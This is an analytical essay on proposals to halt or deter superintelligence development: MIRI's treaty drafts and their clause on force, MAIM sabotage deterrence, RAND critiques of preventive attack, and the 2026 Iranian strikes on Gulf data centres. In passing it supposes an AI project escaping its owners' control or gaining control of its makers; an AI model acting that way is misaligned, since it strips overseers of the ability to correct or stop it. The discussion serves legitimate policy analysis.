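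Scher and colleagues copied Article XII almost word for word. The important change is in the executive council that reviews a strike:

| | TIME article, March 2023 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, September 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intelligence that a non-signatory is building a GPU cluster | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence | Unchanged |
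| Earlier steps | None mentioned | Sanctions and similar measures, unless time is short | Unchanged |
| Means | Airstrike | Sabotage, seizure or military action | Unchanged |
| Risk of nuclear war | Governments should accept some | Article XII is silent | Article XII is silent |
| Who decides to strike | Not specified | Any signatory | Any signatory |
| Who reviews the strike | Nobody | A 15-member council, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

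MIRI's short *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, uses milder language. It presents the agreement as a way to avoid wars that frightened states might otherwise start, and describes Article XII as acknowledging a right to “narrow, targeted cyber and military operations”. According to the *Summary*, signatories may use force only in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. Article XII is looser and calls only for other approaches to come first. Between 2023 and 2026, the proposal gained procedures and limits and dropped its discussion of nuclear war, but it still allows attacks on a non-signatory without the Security Council's approval.

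### A coalition that doesn't include everyone

One objection to a halt that covers only some countries is that the others will build superintelligence instead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a country that understood the danger would not want to. They suspect that people who expect defections are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies, and they concede that some government might take that gamble. But 5% was also the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so a government could refuse to join because it accepted the researchers' estimate. It might also agree with Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, which complained that the argument relied on thought experiments and unexamined premises when such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence.

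MIRI's technical governance team gives a more practical answer in a post on LessWrong. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in making advanced chips, from Nvidia's designs to ASML's machines. Non-signatories could not replace their existing chips as they wore out and became obsolete. They could not rent computing from members either, because monitors would check how members' chips were used. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition, so that careless foreign companies could not undercut their own. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring.

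The post lists three remaining problems. A few leading researchers might move to a country outside the halt and greatly boost its programme, so members would threaten them with arrest and offer them paid work on safer research. Members would also have to spend money monitoring each non-signatory. Most seriously, if a non-signatory raced to build superintelligence and members doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the halt and race too. The readiness to use force is partly meant to reassure members that this won't happen.

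The strongest part of MIRI's argument is that controlling chips would make force unnecessary in most cases. This argument weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. MIRI expects a country with few chips to make much slower progress, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage.

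MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt to rivals joining forces against a common enemy, as when China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, or when Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied himself with Stalin. The essay argues that this is a better comparison than arms control, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty left nuclear weapons with the states that had them, whereas a halt would deny superintelligence to everyone. In the essay's scenario, either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is worried enough to hesitate. Some companies and states would still find the promised wealth and power irresistible. Threats would not deter them, so the coalition would have to defeat them by making superintelligence impossible to build.

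This is hard to reconcile with the commentary on Article XII. Scher and colleagues defend an explicit clause on force because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. If the most determined developers ignore threats, the coalition has to expect to carry them out. People who defended the TIME article in 2023 by saying bombing would probably never happen were also relying on deterrence.

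The essay admits that wartime coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that superintelligence is not an external enemy in the way a hostile state is. The first point matters because the MIRI team thinks a halt might have to last for decades. China's civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat, and the alliance between Washington and Moscow was already failing when Baruch presented his plan in 1946. The second matters because the coalition's two leading members would also be the two countries most capable of building superintelligence.

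### Who judges the evidence

Neither draft defines credible evidence or requires a state to get approval before it strikes. The council may recommend protective action, but any signatory may also decide for itself, so one government's misjudgement could be enough to cause a strike (the unilateralist's curse). Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but a treaty need not authorise such action in advance.

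Inspections could settle many doubts about members, which must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council approves a visit. Approval requires a majority of the council in the book's draft but consensus in the November agreement, so under the agreement the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, each of them would gather its own intelligence and receive everything that the agreement's technical staff learned. Non-signatories have no duty to admit inspectors, so the evidence would be weakest against the countries that the clause on outsiders is meant for.

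Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox as one precedent, which shows the danger of using force on suspicion. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, which had obstructed UN inspectors, to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. The suspicion that Iraq had such weapons later led to the mistaken invasion of 2003.

### Whether the treaty can bind outsiders

Article XII relies on self-defence to justify force against non-signatories. It leaves intact their protection under the UN Charter, which no treaty could override. States have a right to self-defence with or without a treaty, so other countries' signatures add nothing to the legal case for striking a country that never signed.

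The drafters' two main legal precedents are Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorise force, and Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both support going through the Security Council, which Article XII treats as one of several things to try first. Their other examples, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the airstrikes of 2025, show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but no treaty authorised these attacks. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedent shows such measures are possible, not that they will work.

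Signing would still matter politically, because every member would have promised not to retaliate on an outsider's behalf. Suppose China struck a data centre in a NATO country that had not joined the halt. The United States would have promised its NATO allies that it would help defend that country, and promised the treaty's other members that it would not treat the strike as a provocation.

Taiwan is an even harder case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would not accept its signature as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without something similar, Taiwan would be outside the agreement, which would permit China to act against forbidden AI work there. Article XII forbids using protective action as a pretext for taking territory,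 but China already considers Taiwan its own territory.

### Whether a review afterwards restrains anyone

Under the book's draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council would sit on the executive council with ten elected members. None would have a veto, so a majority could condemn an American or Chinese strike. Scher and colleagues replaced this body with a council of the United States and China, which other countries may join later. It acts only by consensus, and their text doesn't bar members from voting on their own conduct, so either founder could block a finding against itself. Baruch opposed this kind of veto, and here the two states best able to carry out a strike would hold it.

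Scher and colleagues think the council has to reflect who holds power in AI, and that a small one can act quickly. They are probably right that neither Washington nor Beijing would let thirteen other governments judge its use of force. But the review would then mainly restrain weaker members.

The penalties for a wrongful strike are also poorly suited to it. They are the same as for any other violation: extra monitoring of the attacker's AI work, the loss of AI hardware, sanctions, or a recommendation that others take protective action. Neither draft provides compensation for the victim. Buchanan and Keohane would make a state present its evidence before attacking, whereas a review under Article XII would begin after the strike had destroyed much of the evidence.

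### If the United States or China broke the agreement

Article XII also applies to the founders. If an American company secretly trained a forbidden model, China could destroy the data centre under the agreement, and the United States would already have promised not to retaliate. That promise would be unreliable, because a government willing to break the halt would be unlikely to keep its promise to accept being bombed. The council could not recommend a response without the accused founder's agreement. The other founder would then have to tolerate the violation or risk nuclear war, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023.

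The drafters first answer that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children have no reason to cheat. This works only while both governments hold that belief, and a change of president could end it. Their second answer is to catch violations early, before anyone has to consider a strike. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, expected inspectors to find big data centres but was unsure how to verify that neither country had set aside some chips and a few top scientists for a secret project.

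Scher and colleagues also mention ways to disable a violator's chips without an attack. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments, or keep important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. These ideas deal with the nuclear problem better than anything in Article XII, but the drafters left them out of the agreement to keep its deterrents to a minimum. The technology isn't ready either, since present chips, Scher warned, are not secure against a state that physically owns them. A shut-off switch would also let a rival shut down a country's ordinary AI services.

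A stricter agreement could make force less necessary by getting rid of the chips. While they exist, a founding state that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They left the hardware in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and because they thought governments were more likely to accept that. One drawback is that their agreement depends more on Article XII.

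### Where governments stood in December 2026

Scher said in 2025 that the most obvious thing missing was political will, and it was still missing at the end of 2026. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scher and colleagues imagine six stages on the way to a full agreement and its aftermath. Declarations and channels of this kind belong to the first two, and negotiations over a limit on training begin only in the third.

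Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

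## 2025 and 2026: what security scholars expect from strikes on AI projects

Yudkowsky and MIRI want governments to stop superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone, whoever builds it. In 2025 specialists in war and deterrence began to study a different motive for attacking AI projects. A government might fear that a rival would build superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Leaders who put the chance of catastrophe close to zero can still have this fear, so states might attack each other's data centres even if nobody in power accepts Yudkowsky's forecast.

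### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They wanted to limit the spread of advanced chips, keep the United States competitive in AI and develop a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

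The theory begins with the threat from a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If the project went wrong and the AI escaped its owners' control, it would threaten other states too. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article presenting the paper, calls a nation on the verge of superintelligence a national security emergency for its rivals.

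Those rivals would first spy on the project, then covertly disrupt its training runs, for instance by cyberattack. If that failed, they could physically damage data centres. Each step would be a warning to the developer that worse might follow.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the prospect of sabotage to deter developers because leading AI projects are easy to damage. They note that the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that company security is remarkably lax and that the chip supply chain is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a country in a race can't easily spare. If the United States and China can each ruin the other's project, neither can count on reaching superintelligence alone, and both have less reason to try. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.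 They also want governments to discuss which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage, and to let each other verify what they are building.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it therefore doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who was responsible. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. That precedent is worrying because inspectors lost access to Iran's sites after the bombing, and MAIM relies on rivals being able to see each other's work.

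*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of what frightened states would do anyway, and it recommends ways to make the situation less dangerous rather than attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the paper's prediction that rivals will sabotage each other from its recommendation that governments make this arrangement more stable. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director calls the paper “a call to action”. Hendrycks and Khoja don't urge anyone to attack now, but they write that disruption “would clearly be warranted” if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing their own successors.

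### How MAIM differs from a halt

| | MIRI's treaty drafts | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop everyone from building superintelligence | Stop any one state from getting it alone |
| Trigger | Credible evidence of forbidden AI work | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat to its survival |
| Authority | An agreement, plus a claim of self-defence against outsiders | Each state's own judgement |
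| Training in the meantime | Forbidden above the compute cap | Continues while rivals can watch and disrupt it |

In the version of MAIM that Delaney considers most attractive to its supporters, the United States and China slowly improve their AI together, each under threat of sabotage. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate would find this inadequate, because it would allow more time for safety research but could still lead to a disaster that neither country knows how to prevent.

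Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support, but they expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees a critical distinction between a pre-emptive strike and a coalition's threat to act against extreme violations of agreed safety standards. The coalition's threat is based on well-defined rules, while states are tempted to strike pre-emptively partly because no such rules exist. This favours a halt treaty over MAIM, at least among countries that accepted the standards, since other countries might see little difference between the coalition's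 threat and a pre-emptive strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary governments won't agree to a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They argue that MAIM can lead to an enforceable treaty, because rivals who already watch and threaten each other's projects will have a reason to accept the inspections that can support one.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Within weeks, RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, published a critical response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr has since restated the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that few leaders would believe a threat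 to start a nuclear war over a research programme.

MAIM's defenders can answer that sabotage doesn't have to destroy every site. If a company's security is poor, a few well-placed disruptions might delay its most advanced project. By Delaney's own test, China's attacks would succeed if they delayed American AI development by at least six months. Enforcing a halt against a great power is much harder, because every large site would have to stay shut for years or decades. The RAND objection is therefore stronger against an enforcement clause aimed at the United States or China than against MAIM.

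Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threatened attack would do enough harm to deter a government. A government loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as it would in a successful attack, so it has little to lose by continuing. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 units and would lose 1 unit more by being attacked than by stopping voluntarily. If an attack has a 90% chance of working, the expected gain from racing is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1, or 0.1, so racing is still slightly better than stopping. The threat would deter this government only if the attack's chance of success were above about 91%.

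Harsher consequences would lower that figure. If the developer lost 5 units in an attack instead of 1, a success rate of 67% would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the losses to grow, because a determined developer would have to spend heavily on protection and would face stronger measures as it ignored each warning. But stronger measures are also more dangerous for the state that takes them, so a threat to use them is more likely to look like a bluff. The objection also applies to a halt. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's November 2025 agreement, made the same criticism of MAIM, although the agreement's own protective actions mainly threaten the loss of AI equipment.

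Rivals also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the inventors of MAIM admit. Mazarr doubts that intelligence could be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. The two are easy to tell apart in principle, but a company could move from one to the other over many months by gradually handing more work to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) says that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and that such a shift may be in its early stages.

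The defenders reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, although the exact threshold is unclear. The argument is fair for attacks, which everybody recognises as hostile, but less convincing for AI research, because a company may believe it is doing nothing wrong and its government may not know how a foreign intelligence agency interprets the work.

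Abecassis warned that an intelligence recursion might take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years and that better monitoring would let governments set earlier red lines. Compute caps have an advantage here because a government can know before it starts a training run whether the run would exceed the limit.

The RAND scholars worried most that MAIM would make war more likely. They wrote that each side would study the other's AI programme with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be “a hair-trigger balance of AI terror”. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the condition that kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike first successfully.

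Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their theory. They are right that states could attack each other even if the theory had never been published. Some of their proposals, such as inspections and regular talks, would reduce the risk of a mistake. But they also want governments to leave their AI projects exposed, and a government that doubts its warning system may feel it has to use its capacity for sabotage before losing it.

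### When leaders might attack

Mazarr's colleagues at RAND have studied more generally when AI might lead to preventive attacks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the variables in their framework:

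- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much each would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extortion by it, is inevitable anyway.

They find preventive attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Desperate leaders might still gamble on an attack if they expected a rival bent on their destruction to gain a permanent advantage, and thought they could prevent this without starting a general war.

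Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. The study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state with AGI might attack because it could have better weapons and a brief chance to make its lead permanent. MAIM, by contrast, is mainly about the country that has fallen behind.

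If the members of MIRI's proposed coalition bombed an outsider's data centre, other countries would wonder whether the coalition was protecting humanity or its own lead in AI. MIRI's rules against using force for wider aims are meant to address that suspicion, but they can't remove it while the members still own the most powerful computers.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney uses a standard model of war to explain why rivals may fight even though both would do better to settle. Suppose a strong country has an 80% chance of winning a war against a weak one. The weak country could hand over 80% of the expected spoils, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. The bargain can fail if the two sides have different private information about their strength, or if one can't be trusted to keep its word later.

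An AI race has both problems. Governments and companies hide their progress, and Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made today would still bind it once it became dominant. An effective halt would help with both. Inspections would replace some of the guesswork about rivals' progress, and because no country would gain superintelligence, none would need to trust a dominant country to treat it well. This is a serious argument for a halt even for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't show how to get the first agreement signed.

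China's leaders may not have the fear that MAIM describes. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that they might prefer to let American companies take the lead and then copy them, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate because opponents adapt. If policymakers agree, they will have less reason to attack.

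Delaney roughly estimates the chance of each step from personal judgement. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This outcome need not mean nuclear war, but the risk is large compared with the 25% chance of success. The first estimate may be too high if Chinese officials remain as relaxed as Mazarr reports.

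### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

The fear of domination depends on superintelligence being able to defeat a country armed with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, thinks this very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably calculate its chance of success, and that the defender could make the problem harder with decoys and random movements. A perfect defence against nuclear attack would be harder still, because the other side could change how it delivered its weapons.

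If Fearon is right, a country that reaches AGI first still can't safely invade the United States or China, or force either to give up something vital, though it might win border disputes or grow much richer. He concludes that the danger doesn't justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack.

Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that the only rational policy would then be to try to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. He uses this conclusion to show that the assumption makes sensible policy impossible, but Yudkowsky recommends something close to it. The two are partly discussing different dangers. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, and a nuclear arsenal can't deter something that doesn't fear retaliation or has already gained control of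 its makers. He gives good reasons to doubt that one country could use AI to conquer another, but he doesn't show that AI would remain under anyone's control.

By Fearon's argument, strikes on a nuclear power also look more dangerous, since the target could still retaliate. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. Leaders who expected a foreign training run to kill everyone would accept a very high risk, and so would the target's leaders if they thought that giving in would end their independence. The two sides could then escalate to a level of risk that neither wanted at the start.

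*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, and that a government might do the same if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. It adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous, and that even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make leaders quicker to fire.

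An attack much smaller than an airstrike could escalate into a larger war. Mueller thinks major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Small or deniable attacks are harder to prevent. He is certain that some attacks would be too limited to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold lies, possibly not even the country under attack. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so its government might see an attack on a single project as the start of a wider campaign.

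Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, which offers some reassurance, and Mueller adds that wars between states are exceptional even though hostility between them is common. But part of the nuclear rivals' restraint has been not attacking important targets in each other's homelands, which an enforcement clause would require them to do. The absence of major wars is therefore better evidence that avoiding such attacks is wise than evidence of what would follow one.

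### How a country could avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. A country can hide, defend or duplicate its AI projects so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure the rival and offer benefits to make peace look more attractive than war. He also says a country might reduce the danger by attacking the rival's offensive capabilities first, though between the United States and China this could set off a major war.

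Protection works without promises about future behaviour, but it is expensive, and an attacker can strike whatever remains exposed. Retaliation may be cheaper, but the victim has to identify the attacker and be willing to carry out its threat. A rival may go right up to a precise red line, or doubt that a vague one exists. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade. A country losing the AI race might even welcome retaliation against its own AI projects, since it would be giving up a weaker programme to destroy a stronger one.

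These strategies can work against each other. A country can't both secure its data centres against attack and leave them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also give it better tools for an attack. Mueller favours measures with few such drawbacks, including backup capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack.

Many of the RAND scholars prefer protection to the vulnerability that MAIM requires. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI work across hardened, duplicated data centres if AGI depends on huge amounts of computing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict AI progress. Mazarr wants Washington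 and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, along with continued investment, good intelligence and stronger protection for society as a whole. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance.

Mazarr's advice to disperse and harden data centres conflicts with the MIRI drafts, which would gather chips at declared sites. Dispersal and hardening would lower the risk of a preventive attack but make the data centres harder to inspect and shut down. Mazarr's approach would protect the projects that most need to stop if superintelligence is as deadly as Yudkowsky believes, but if Yudkowsky is wrong, a halt would leave useful computers exposed to attack for little benefit.

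### Why the same belief can lead to agreement or war

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of war more than its real capabilities do. A weapon that can't work may still provoke an attack if a rival believes it will. A RAND exercise gives this view some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. An exercise is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but bypassing those procedures could let a mistake go uncaught.

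Advocates of a halt need leaders to take advanced AI very seriously, because nobody will accept intrusive inspections, give up valuable chips or threaten a nuclear power over a technology that seems ordinary. Yet according to Burdette and Demelash, leaders who expect AI to be decisive are also the most likely to attack. Clark describes the resulting dilemma for government advisers, who can either explain how powerful AI may become and raise the risk of war, or keep quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential while its rival feels insecure.

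The danger depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Those who think it will be decisive but controllable have a reason to build it and to stop everyone else from building it, while those who think it will kill its makers have only a reason to stop everyone else. If Washington and Beijing both expected to die, they could agree to halt and would seldom need to threaten each other. If only one did, the other would see its warnings as a trick to slow a competitor, and the government that expected to die might conclude that force was the only option left.

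Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in a series of games between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest version each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. When Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, conditions for cooperation can appear. Root assumes that both governments recognise the shared danger, but halt advocates have not yet convinced both of them of it.

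Arguments that superintelligence could kill everyone usually begin by explaining how powerful it would be. A president might accept that part but trust American engineers to keep control. The warning would then give the United States more reason to race to build superintelligence, and the other side more reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that silence won't help, because intelligence agencies already study AI and many American national security analysts understand the stakes. They think an opaque race would invite panic. Sarah Kreps also thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have achieved, and concludes that faster and more open development might be safer. A halt would lengthen the period before AGI, so her argument implies that it would need reliable inspections from the beginning. A government that became convinced of the danger only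 when a rival seemed close to success would have a strong motive to attack and little time to check its evidence.

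## 2026: strikes on Gulf data centres and the debate about striking China's

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes broke parts of the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

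Banks and payment platforms in the region lost digital services. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, think Iran wanted to punish American companies and their local customers, and to warn of more attacks if it didn't get what it wanted. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets.

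AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the others. This separation offers limited protection when an attacker hits several sites in the same region, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data its customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). More than six months after the attack, the company was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

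Iran attacked Amazon the day after the war began, so the attack could not have started it. Iran later escalated with its strike on Oracle and its list of companies. The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can separate its response to the loss of Amazon's buildings from the rest of its campaign. Washington did not have to decide in March whether to go to war over a bombed data centre, as a government attacked in peacetime would.

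### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

Iran's stated reason matters legally because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on objects that make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. Attacking the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time. This definition of a lawful target is widely accepted as customary law, and a cloud data centre could meet it if armed forces were running operations on its servers.

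Some American officers have described data centres in ways that would help an attacker justify a strike. Fortune (2026) reported that the retired Air Force general David Deptula called data “a strategic asset” and argued that data infrastructure would be key to connecting the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft and drones. The United States also interprets the legal test more broadly than many other countries, and accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. An adversary could apply the same reasoning to American cloud companies. But the test applies to a particular building at a particular time. Deptula's general point does not establish what the servers in Bahrain were doing, and Iran's listing of 18 companies did not make everything they own a lawful target.

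Even when a building is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. It is unclear how to count lost data. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations, leaves open whether data is an object that the laws of war protect, because its experts could not agree, according to the newsletter thedreydossier. If data isn't protected, an attacker might not have to count destroyed bank and medical records, but would still have to count the deaths and injuries expected to result from losing them. The Red Cross has asked governments to update the rules.

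A site where a private company is training a new AI model fits the legal definition of a military target less well than a cloud site that armed forces already use. An unfinished model contributes nothing to the fighting, so an attacker would have to show that the armed forces intended to use it once it was ready. The case for an enforcement strike would be that the model might kill everyone regardless of its owner's intentions, and the definition was not written for that kind of danger. The attacker would also need a legal basis for using force at all.

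### What the Gulf strikes reveal about enforcing a halt

The attack confirmed that data centres are physically vulnerable. Brookings notes that they are expensive to hide, and that reinforced buildings, underground construction and air defences are costly and do not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. The Emirates are nevertheless considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Oscar Delaney counted Chinese sabotage as successful if it delayed American AI development by six months. Iran kept some of Amazon's facilities shut for longer than that, though closing a few buildings is much easier than delaying a country's AI industry.

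The strikes are weak evidence that force could halt AI, partly because Iran could achieve its aim of punishing Amazon and frightening other companies without stopping the computing for good. Much of the computing soon resumed elsewhere. AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer that kept a copy of a half-trained model abroad could likewise resume training if it had enough chips there. A coalition enforcing a halt would therefore have to control the chips in other countries as well as destroy the original site.

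The attack doesn't seem to have discouraged construction much either. According to Haranas, Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Vogt and Kollars found that security worries had not fully scared investors away from the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and Oman were committing to data centres that would draw several gigawatts.

Nobody has publicly identified any of the damaged sites as a training site for a leading AI model. Ordinary cloud data centres rely mostly on conventional processors, while AI training needs dense clusters of GPUs. A future attack in the Gulf could harm AI development more, because in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

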